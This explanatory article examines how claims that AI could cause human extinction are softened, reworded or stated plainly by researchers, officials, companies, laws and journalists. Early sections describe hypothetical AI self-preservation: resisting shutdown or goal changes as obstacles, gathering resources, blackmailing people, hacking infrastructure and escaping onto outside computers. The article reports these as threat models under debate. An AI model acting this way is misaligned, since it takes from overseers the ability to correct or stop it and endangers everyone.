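# How the Risk of Human Extinction from AI Is Worded in Public, and the "Don't Look Up" Comparison

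## The extinction claim and the words used in its place

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is a possible future in which advanced AI systems cause the death of everyone on Earth. Some of the modern field's founding scientists think the chance is high enough that governments should act, and the heads of several leading AI companies have signed a statement to that effect. Other prominent scientists consider the idea science fiction. In public, people often replace the claim with a warning about jobs or some unspecified serious harm. People who find this alarming compare it with *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which astronomers warn of an approaching comet and society fails to act. Others think the milder wording is sensible, or that extinction is the wrong subject.

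The claim is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Its bluntest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* states that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI's research leaders put the likelihood "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, made the same case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central sentence, which a review in Lawfare quotes, ends "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they mean it literally.

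### How superintelligence could kill everyone

The argument has several steps, any of which a reader can doubt, and it starts with how companies make AI. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are random at first. An automatic process repeatedly adjusts each weight according to whether it made the right output more or less likely. The resulting system works, but its engineers cannot tell what its aims are by looking at the weights. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, Yudkowsky and Soares see a parallel in evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but it did so by giving them a liking for sweetness, and once they had the technology they invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Training that rewards an AI for pleasing people might likewise give it a different drive,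 which matches human wishes only while the system has few options.

Customers want AI that can persist through long, difficult tasks, which means it has to keep finding ways around obstacles. MIRI's researchers point out that a person who tries to switch the system off is also an obstacle, even if the system has no survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is running. A person who tries to change its goals is an obstacle too. Money, computing power and influence help with nearly any goal.

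*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a version of the argument that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's AI, gave in September 2026. Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that nobody had meant that. This did not much reassure Hinton, who thought a system far smarter than humans would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

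Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems, is different from extinction, but MIRI's researchers offer several reasons why it would lead there. A superintelligence could find other uses for the matter and energy in the air, water, sunlight and food that keep humans alive. Humans would also be potential rivals, if only because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. And a system that multiplied its machinery fast enough could make the planet uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone. None of these reasons involves malice, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position with that of orangutans, whose forests people clear because they want the land.

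To address whether humans could fight back, MIRI's researchers ask readers to picture an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than anyone alive, which comes to about two centuries of thinking a week. They concede that physical experiments would slow it down. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with no body could begin by paying or blackmailing people to act for it, then break into the computers that run critical infrastructure, and eventually control its own robots.

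Not everyone who fears losing control of AI warns of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as adding that "most people could die" if that happened. Since "most people" is not everyone, Christiano may not hold the extinction claim at all, in which case his wording does not soften it.

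### The 2023 statement and the present division

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed as heads of the leading laboratories, but Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind the GPT models.

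The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks", and that the short text was an attempt to overcome this. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90%. This must have helped to gather names, but it also limits what a signature can prove about any one signatory's views.

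Several people have since given numbers, usually called p(doom), for the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios gives Hinton's estimate of extinction as 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's as up to 20%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while backing a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Bengio has warned of extinction within ten years by machines with their own "preservation goals". Surveys of AI researchers suggest that the worry extends well beyond these few people.

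People reject the claim for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blames recent break-ins by AI agents on leaky test environments and poor oversight. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, disputes the reasoning behind the claim. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that no step in Hinton's argument for it was credible. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and to attend to the harms AI is already causing.

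Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is less dismissive. It argues that superintelligence would be extremely risky to build before researchers solve alignment, but that it is remote, so policymakers should spend most of their effort on nearer harms. Part of this argument rested on evidence that AI progress had slowed, which is now out of date because of the past year's leaps in autonomy and in AI's contribution to AI research, which Axios describes. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, found no consensus among experts on the likelihood of catastrophe. The article quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than a hundred independent experts and calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

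### Framing, and four things that happen to the claim

Anyone who talks about a danger this large and uncertain has to choose what to stress. Communication researchers call this framing, and most of them start from Robert Entman's definition, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces. For Entman, people frame a subject when they pick out parts of it and make those parts "more salient", or prominent, so as to favour one account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it.

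A few words can change all four of those parts. If the problem is that everyone may die, the cause is building systems that nobody can control, the moral judgment is that the companies are gambling with other people's lives, and the remedy is to slow down or stop. If the problem is lost work, the cause is automation, the moral question is who shares in the gains, and the remedy is retraining or a tax. Both frames can be honest. The 2023 statement is also a frame, since it places AI beside two dangers that governments already take seriously.

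Suppose a researcher tells a parliamentary committee, "Superintelligent AI could kill every human being." Four things can happen to that sentence when others pass it on or the researcher repeats it elsewhere.

| Rewording | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Another risk takes the place of extinction | "We heard today that AI could put millions of people out of work." |
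| Vagueness | The harm loses its content | "Advanced AI could cause significant harm." |
| Redefinition | The strong word stays and its meaning shrinks | "For a translator with no clients left, AI is already an existential risk." |
| Listing | Extinction stays, as one item among milder ones | "Concerns about AI include bias, fraud, copyright, job losses and human extinction." |

Replacing the extinction claim with a different one produces a clear claim that may well be true, so someone who missed the original has no reason to suspect that anything was removed. A vague sentence is harder to fault, because "significant harm" covers both extinction and a large theft of data, and each listener can assume whichever seems more likely.

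The word "existential" is easy to redefine because people already use it loosely. In technical use, existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In everyday English, almost anything can face an existential threat. Jordan used the word this way when he told Cerf that competition from freely available Chinese models could become an "existential threat" to OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning it could bankrupt them. His meaning was clear, but the same looseness lets a speaker keep the word while changing the subject from the human species to one person's livelihood.

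Listing extinction with other risks keeps the word, but the effect depends on what else is in the list. The 2023 statement lists extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When it comes after copyright, it reads like another routine policy issue.

### When a milder phrase is a euphemism

A euphemism is a milder expression that a speaker uses in place of one they know to be more exact or more disturbing. "Passed away" is a euphemism because the person who says it knows that someone has died. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone, and describes that risk as "significant harm", is also using a euphemism. But a speaker who talks about jobs and doubts that AI will kill anyone on that scale is making a different claim. They may be mistaken, even dangerously so, but they aren't hiding what they believe.

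Marcus and the Brookings commentary are easy to classify because both state their view of extinction openly before turning to other harms. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, is harder to classify. In an interview with Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, he described the recent break-ins by AI agents as security incidents, declined to predict the future, and suggested better security practice as the more attainable place to start. He may have no firm belief about extinction, in which case he isn't softening one.

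Whether a milder wording is a euphemism also depends on what the person rewording the claim believes. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator read out Altman's own words about a threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs. If the senator sincerely thought so, this was a misreading, not a euphemism, whatever Altman himself believed.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on what a speaker privately believes, and outsiders mostly have only public words. The speakers also have jobs, colleagues and lawyers to consider. When Christiano posted a *personal statement on joining the openai board* to the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that he had softened his tone because he was now a director, and that readers should extrapolate to what he would otherwise have written. The commenter may be right, but this is an inference about a text that already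 mentions permanent loss of control and mass death, and readers who extrapolate far enough can treat any statement as a euphemism for something worse.

People who speak bluntly about extinction may also be suspected of believing less than they say. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios, many people took the post for a communications blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Jordan calls the companies' appeals for a slowdown "theater". If observers can assume that mild speakers believe more than they admit and blunt speakers believe less than they claim, they can't use the wording as evidence of what either group believes.

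Beliefs about extinction also come in degrees, and the terms used to express them vary. MIRI's document quotes two remarks by Hinton. In one, he says he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next twenty years. In the other, from April 2024, he puts the risk "of the existential threat" above 50%. A person could hold both views without softening either, because the first figure concerns extinction by a deadline, while the second has no deadline and uses the wider term. Hinton may still be giving officials a lower number than the one he believes, but these remarks don't establish that.

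Silence about extinction is even weaker evidence. A company head who talks about unemployment when asked about unemployment may simply be answering the question.

Good evidence that a person understated their belief would be either a record of them stating the stronger belief, on the same question and at about the same time, or their admission that they chose milder words on purpose. A signature from 2023 helps a little. It shows that the signatory once thought extinction worth a public warning, but it doesn't show how likely they thought it was or whether their view has changed. Official declarations and company policies are even harder to interpret because they have many drafters, who may disagree about extinction. A phrase such as "significant harm" can be a euphemism for one drafter and the honest opinion of another.

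## How officials, companies and laws have reworded the risk

### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

The best-recorded case of an extinction claim turning into a claim about jobs comes from a US Senate hearing on AI. On May 16, 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In his opening statement, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, then described "perhaps the biggest nightmare" as a new industrial revolution in which millions of workers would lose their jobs (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

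*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) gives a verbatim record of the exchange that followed. Blumenthal read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare in the long term. He asked Altman to say "what your biggest nightmare is, and whether you share that concern".

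Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected a "significant impact" but thought its exact form was very hard to predict. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks and would automate some jobs entirely, but that better jobs would replace them. He didn't mention that the quotation wasn't about jobs. Montgomery, who spoke next, checked that the question was "on the jobs point" and talked about retraining.

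Marcus was gloomier about jobs than the others because he thought AI would eventually replace a large fraction of human work. He added that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen "in a lot of different ways", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Nobody asked him what the harm was, and Blumenthal passed to Senator Josh Hawley, who asked about elections.

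So within a few minutes, Blumenthal and Altman had reworded the claim in two of the four ways. Blumenthal replaced extinction with unemployment, and after Marcus ruled out unemployment, Altman replaced it with something vague. Marcus didn't use the word extinction either.

Blumenthal's interpretation was wrong. The sentence comes from a 2015 post on Altman's personal blog, where he wrote that an engineered virus was more likely to appear than superhuman AI, but was unlikely to destroy every human in the way such an AI could. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs*, he called human extinction the worst-case scenario in an interview earlier in 2023, and two weeks after the hearing he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. That he described the risk more strongly both before and after the hearing is strong evidence that he chose a euphemism there.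 A comment in The Japan Times called his answer "more vague and frightening" than the senator's nightmare. It was certainly vaguer, and a listener new to the subject could easily have taken it to mean election interference.

Altman's written evidence doesn't mention extinction either. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) has separate headings for privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the labour market. The closest it comes to mentioning extinction is a promise to test for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". One footnote cites *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential, but the testimony itself doesn't repeat that statement.

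Altman's answer can be read more kindly. Blumenthal had asked two questions together, ending with the one about jobs, and it is awkward to correct a committee chairman in public about one's own words. "Significant harm to the world" also describes extinction, so Altman did not lie under oath. The best point in his favour comes from later in the hearing, when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that part of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI "to kill all of us", and asked what they would do about it. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. That is a serious answer to the worry about extinction, though Altman again left it to someone else to name it. The hearing also counts against the claim that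 AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit, since Altman had a clear opportunity to do so and did not take it.

Blumenthal did not repeat his misreading on July 25, when he opened another hearing, with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, by speaking of dangers up to "potentially even human extinction". His office's summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quotes him asking about "superhuman AI" that could decide "on its own" to contaminate Washington's water supply. Bengio replied that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely to appear. Blumenthal's July remarks make it more plausible that he had simply misunderstood in May. Even so, the summary covers election security first and rogue AI second, and doesn't include the word "extinction".

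Unlike Altman, Amodei told the senators what he was leaving out of his short remarks. He said that his written testimony covered three groups of risks, the last being whether autonomous models might threaten humanity, and that he would speak about the middle group, especially biological weapons. This was a milder danger, but senators who wanted to ask about the threat to humanity knew that his testimony covered it.

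When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on American competitiveness, Zvi Mowshowitz counted "almost zero" mentions of catastrophic risks and none of existential risks in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. One legislator joked about "Terminator and Skynet coming after us" before asking for five words on how to win the AI race. Altman, who had proposed licensing in 2023, now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Mowshowitz's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. This seems plausible, though a witness at a hearing about competitiveness has little reason to bring up extinction.

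### The White House briefing room

At the White House on March 30, 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes Yudkowsky's sentence in full.

Doocy made the claim stronger still. In the American Presidency Project transcript, he tells the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that according to an expert everyone will die "if there is not an indefinite pause on AI development", then asks, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" His version leaves out both "most likely" and the condition that someone first has to build a superhuman AI.

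Reporters in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that a "comprehensive process" was in place, a phrase she used five times in the exchange. She also referred him to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which she had described as covering safety, civil rights and civil liberties. When Doocy asked whether anything could be more dramatic than everyone dying, she agreed that it was "pretty dramatic", thanked him for the drama and called on someone else.

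Her answer replaced everyone's death with the vaguer "AI-related risks", and the document she offered in response was mostly about other problems. The setting explains much of this. The previous question was whether President Biden would throw the first pitch of the baseball season, and Doocy had phrased his own as a joke. Press secretaries also avoid announcing policy that doesn't exist yet. People may have laughed at Doocy's manner rather than the idea, although a reporter forecasting nuclear war probably wouldn't have gotten the same laugh.

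Two months later, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a reporter told John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, that experts were warning of human extinction and asked whether the council took this seriously. Nobody laughed. According to the American Presidency Project, Kirby spoke of "promise" and "peril", mentioned a recent meeting with technology executives, and said the administration was taking "this" extremely seriously. His answer was technically yes, but he didn't mention extinction, so anyone who saw only his reply wouldn't have known that the reporter had asked about it.

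### Sunak, Harris and the Bletchley Declaration

In autumn 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, three official texts published within eight days of each other dealt with the same danger differently.

The first was *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given on October 26. Sunak told his audience that he would not hide the risks from them. He listed weapons, terrorism, fraud and child abuse, and said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He then read out all of the Center for AI Safety's sentence, including the word "extinction". Immediately afterwards he said that people need not lose sleep over this "right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

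Sunak's speech doesn't fit any of the four kinds of rewording well. He put extinction at the end of a list, but he gave it more space than any other item and did not change its meaning. He made it sound less urgent by calling it unlikely and telling listeners how worried to be, and he promised them "peace of mind" three times. Someone who puts the risk at 90% would find this maddening, but it is an honest way to disagree, because listeners heard the claim before his opinion of it. He also concluded that leaders have a responsibility to act on a serious danger even if it is uncertain. He announced an AI Safety Institute to study risks ranging from bias "through to the most extreme risks of all", but said he would not rush to regulate. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had read out the same sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament that September,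 so two of Europe's most senior politicians had named extinction in prepared speeches by the time of the summit.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave the standard example of redefining "existential" in a London speech on November 1, though the speech is more careful than its reputation suggests. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) first used the word in its strong sense. She said AI could enable cyberattacks on a new scale and biological weapons that endanger millions, and that people call these threats existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then turned to "additional threats" that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner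 threatens her with deepfake photographs, the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

Harris did not say that these harms mattered more than extinction, and she asked for action on "the full spectrum". She also didn't need to stretch the word "existential" to defend the people in her examples, because wrongful imprisonment is bad enough without that label. After her speech, "existential" could mean that one person's life was ruined or that there were no people left, and an official who promised to address existential risks from AI could be promising to address either. Her first definition had also narrowed the claim, because both of her examples of a threat to humanity involve people using AI as a weapon. They leave out an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, which is what Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio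 mainly fear.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) came out at the summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the European Union. Its key sentence refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear. The declaration describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Specialists will recognise this as a reference to AI systems that pursue their own goals, but other readers might take it for a remark about software quality.

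The declaration is vaguely worded, and it lists fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content, all of which it calls "critically important", before it gets to the most advanced models. But it does use the word "catastrophic", and it distinguishes deliberate harm from unintentional harm. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people take extinction risk seriously, noted that the declaration didn't allude to an AI takeover or to everyone dying. The commenter gave the wording a B+, called it slightly better than expected, and was pleased by how many important countries had signed.

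A week before the summit, its host had read the word "extinction" aloud and promised to push for a first international statement on the nature of the risks, so the government that drafted the declaration was able to use the word. But getting 29 parties to agree on a sentence usually means choosing one that the most sceptical can accept, so the declaration doesn't show that any of them feared extinction.

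### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

The summits after Bletchley used milder language. At Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to define thresholds for "severe" risks. The declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit was mainly about access, sustainability and economic opportunity, and listed the future of work among its priorities. Neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

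In the same month Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had succeeded Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Many people concerned about extinction saw this as a retreat. The government said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It was therefore explicitly giving up only the mild end of the range that Sunak had described. "Security" suggests protection against hostile people, whereas "safety" also covers a machine that does harm when nobody intends it, so the new name fits loss of control less well. But the institute went on studying loss of control, and that summer it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The change of name alone is weak evidence that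 the British government had changed its mind about extinction. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute that Harris had announced in London, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The most prominent official text of late 2026 is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which President Emmanuel Macron's office published on November 9. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), opens by calling for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and describes AI as an unprecedented driver of progress. The opening paragraphs say that the risks of the most advanced models are "inherently global", and that no state, company or international organisation can manage "all these risks" alone. They don't say which risks these are,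 and they don't use the word "catastrophic", which appeared in the Bletchley text.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the ten companies that signed alongside six countries, and that the signatories promised mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak, and it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. At least some of the drafters probably had loss of control in mind, because a promise to be able to shut a system down makes most sense if the system might keep running when people want it to stop.

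Macron's own summary of the talks was no more specific. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), he warned of "real risks" to security and said that participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers. These precautions would be as reasonable against a wave of hacking as against extinction. Vague wording appeals to diplomats because governments that disagree completely about the danger can still agree on assessments. But a government that signed because of hacking has not committed to going further if the danger turns out to be larger.

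### Thresholds in company frameworks and in law

Companies and legislatures have to be more specific than diplomats because they must say when a rule applies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that describes how dangerous a model must be before it needs extra safeguards. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such frameworks. All of these texts name the harm they are meant to prevent, and most quantify it.

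| Text | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm to or death of many people; includes existential risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Large-scale devastation, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
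| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Severe harm | No figure |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |

The heads of all three companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, but their frameworks set thresholds at much smaller harms. OpenAI came closest to naming extinction in 2023, when its definition expressly included existential risk. The 2025 definition dropped that clause and replaced "catastrophic" with "severe". It also replaced "many" with the more precise "thousands". OpenAI could have made all these changes just to give its staff a threshold they could apply. Without an account from the drafters, it is impossible to tell whether they also wanted calmer wording.

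Amodei's best-known estimate, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", gives an exact probability but no definite outcome, whereas Anthropic's policy described a definite outcome without a probability. Readers can't work out from the two how likely Amodei thinks it is that everyone will die. Evan Hubinger, who works at the same company, did put a figure on extinction, so someone inside a leading laboratory can do so, although a chief executive's words have larger consequences for customers and investors.

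There are reasons to set the thresholds low. A threshold is the smallest harm that triggers precautions, not a prediction of the largest harm that could occur. A model capable of killing everyone would also be capable of killing thousands, so a policy that takes effect when a model could kill thousands should already be in force. Nobody can run a test for extinction, and frameworks rely mainly on capabilities that a company can test, such as whether a model gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon.

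This defence assumes that dangerous abilities arrive gradually enough for the tests to catch them, and that precautions designed for the smaller disaster also work against the larger one. Securing a model's weights and filtering its answers are sensible ways to stop a terrorist from using it, but they may do little against a system that is trying to escape. Google DeepMind acknowledged part of this problem in its 2025 framework, which added a section on models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. The section describes loss of control quite plainly but still puts it under the heading of severe harm.

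SB 53's definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute materially to the deaths, injuries or damage in the table. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

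Under California's law, it would be a catastrophe if a model escaped its developer's control and disabled a hospital network, killing 60 patients. If a model's bad medical advice killed one person in each of 60 towns, the law wouldn't count it, because there were 60 separate incidents and the model did none of the things the law lists. Unemployment doesn't count either, however many people it affects. In the Senate hearing, jobs had taken the place of extinction, but California's legislators included loss of control in their definition and left out jobs.

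Of the four kinds of rewording, SB 53 is a redefinition. It sets the threshold for "catastrophic" low enough that a serious train crash could meet it if a model had caused the crash. But the definition is printed in the law for anyone to check, unlike when a speaker changes a word's meaning without saying so. The term becomes misleading when people quote it without the threshold. A company that reports on its "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 may be discussing 51 injuries, while a reader who has just read Yudkowsky's book will imagine something about a hundred million times larger.

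The definition needs a number because it has legal effects. Large developers have to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who report it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. Companies need to know in advance what the law requires, employees have to judge whether a worry qualifies for protection, and a court may later have to decide whether they were right. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the phrase "mass casualties" without giving a number, so courts would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries qualified.

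Extinction would be a particularly bad trigger for legal duties. No court could ever find that it had happened, so the duties would depend entirely on estimates of its likelihood, which range from practically zero to above 90%. A developer who agreed with Yann LeCun that the risk is practically zero could conclude in good faith that it had no duties at all. With a threshold of 50 people, the same developer has to comply whatever it thinks about superintelligence. A law with the lower threshold therefore does more for people who fear extinction than a law that named extinction would.

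The European Union's AI Act instead regulates "systemic risk", which it defines by broad effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without specifying a number of deaths. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. The law doesn't need a death count because a company can measure computation before anyone has been harmed. A code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control as one of four specific risks that developers must assess.

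Legislators can write extinction into a law when the law has nothing to enforce against companies. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It requires the government to assess such risks over the following 30 years, including those from emerging technologies. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the resulting assessment in 2024. AI is one of its six subjects, which also include supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets.

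## How journalists have covered the risk

Most people hear about AI from the news, and few read summit declarations or company frameworks, so journalists have a large influence on whether the public encounters the word "extinction". Researchers study journalists' choices through content analysis, in which they sort a sample of articles into categories by fixed rules and count the articles in each.

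### What researchers have counted

Four content analyses cover the period from late 2020 to late 2024. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines three leading US newspapers in a year before the release of ChatGPT. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) looks at quality papers and tabloids in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a much larger sample of English-language news from 27 countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compares six countries.

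| Study | Articles | Period | Who sorted them | Share on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208, all mainly about AI | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three graduate students | "A few" articles |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 that took some view of AI | November 2020 to November 2022 | Eleven trained coders and, separately, a computer model | No separate figure |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that described a harm from AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model | 7.24% |
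| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that described a harm from AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o | No separate category |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles in the 27-country study, or 7.24% of the sample. Economic risks, including job losses, appeared in about 25%, and privacy and discrimination in about 13% each. Allaham and colleagues had started with 42,853 articles about AI, many of which described no harm, so existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of the full collection. Their category was wider than extinction and included loss of control and wars set off by AI.

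The researchers checked 1,060 of GPT-4o's decisions against their own and judged about 15% plainly wrong. The true share for existential risk could therefore be a few points higher or lower, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain the gap between 7% and 25%. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

The researchers started their categories from a list of risks that other scholars had compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The list didn't include existential risk, so the researchers added it when they found the subject in the news.

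Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The six-country study, which examined 7,893 US articles by political leaning, suggests that the content differed too. It had no separate category for extinction and grouped it with chatbot errors under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Within that category, Allaham and colleagues noticed that right-leaning outlets wrote about mass harm or extinction, including AI "annihilat[ing] humankind", while left-leaning ones wrote about AI being unreliable. They gave examples of this contrast but didn't count it, and only about 460 of the articles came from their furthest-right group of outlets. That group also gave less space to social, economic and environmental harms than outlets on the left did (26% of articles against 37%), but outlets just right of centre gave them the most,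 at 40%. The two studies share authors, a database and a period, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Before ChatGPT, the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues examined hardly mentioned extinction or job losses. Only five of the 208 articles raised the fear of mass job losses, which surprised the researchers, and the word "superintelligence" was almost absent. More than half of the articles discussed AI's shortcomings, and a quarter discussed bias and inequality. The coverage in 2021 was mostly about whether AI worked, so job losses were not taking the place of extinction in these newspapers.

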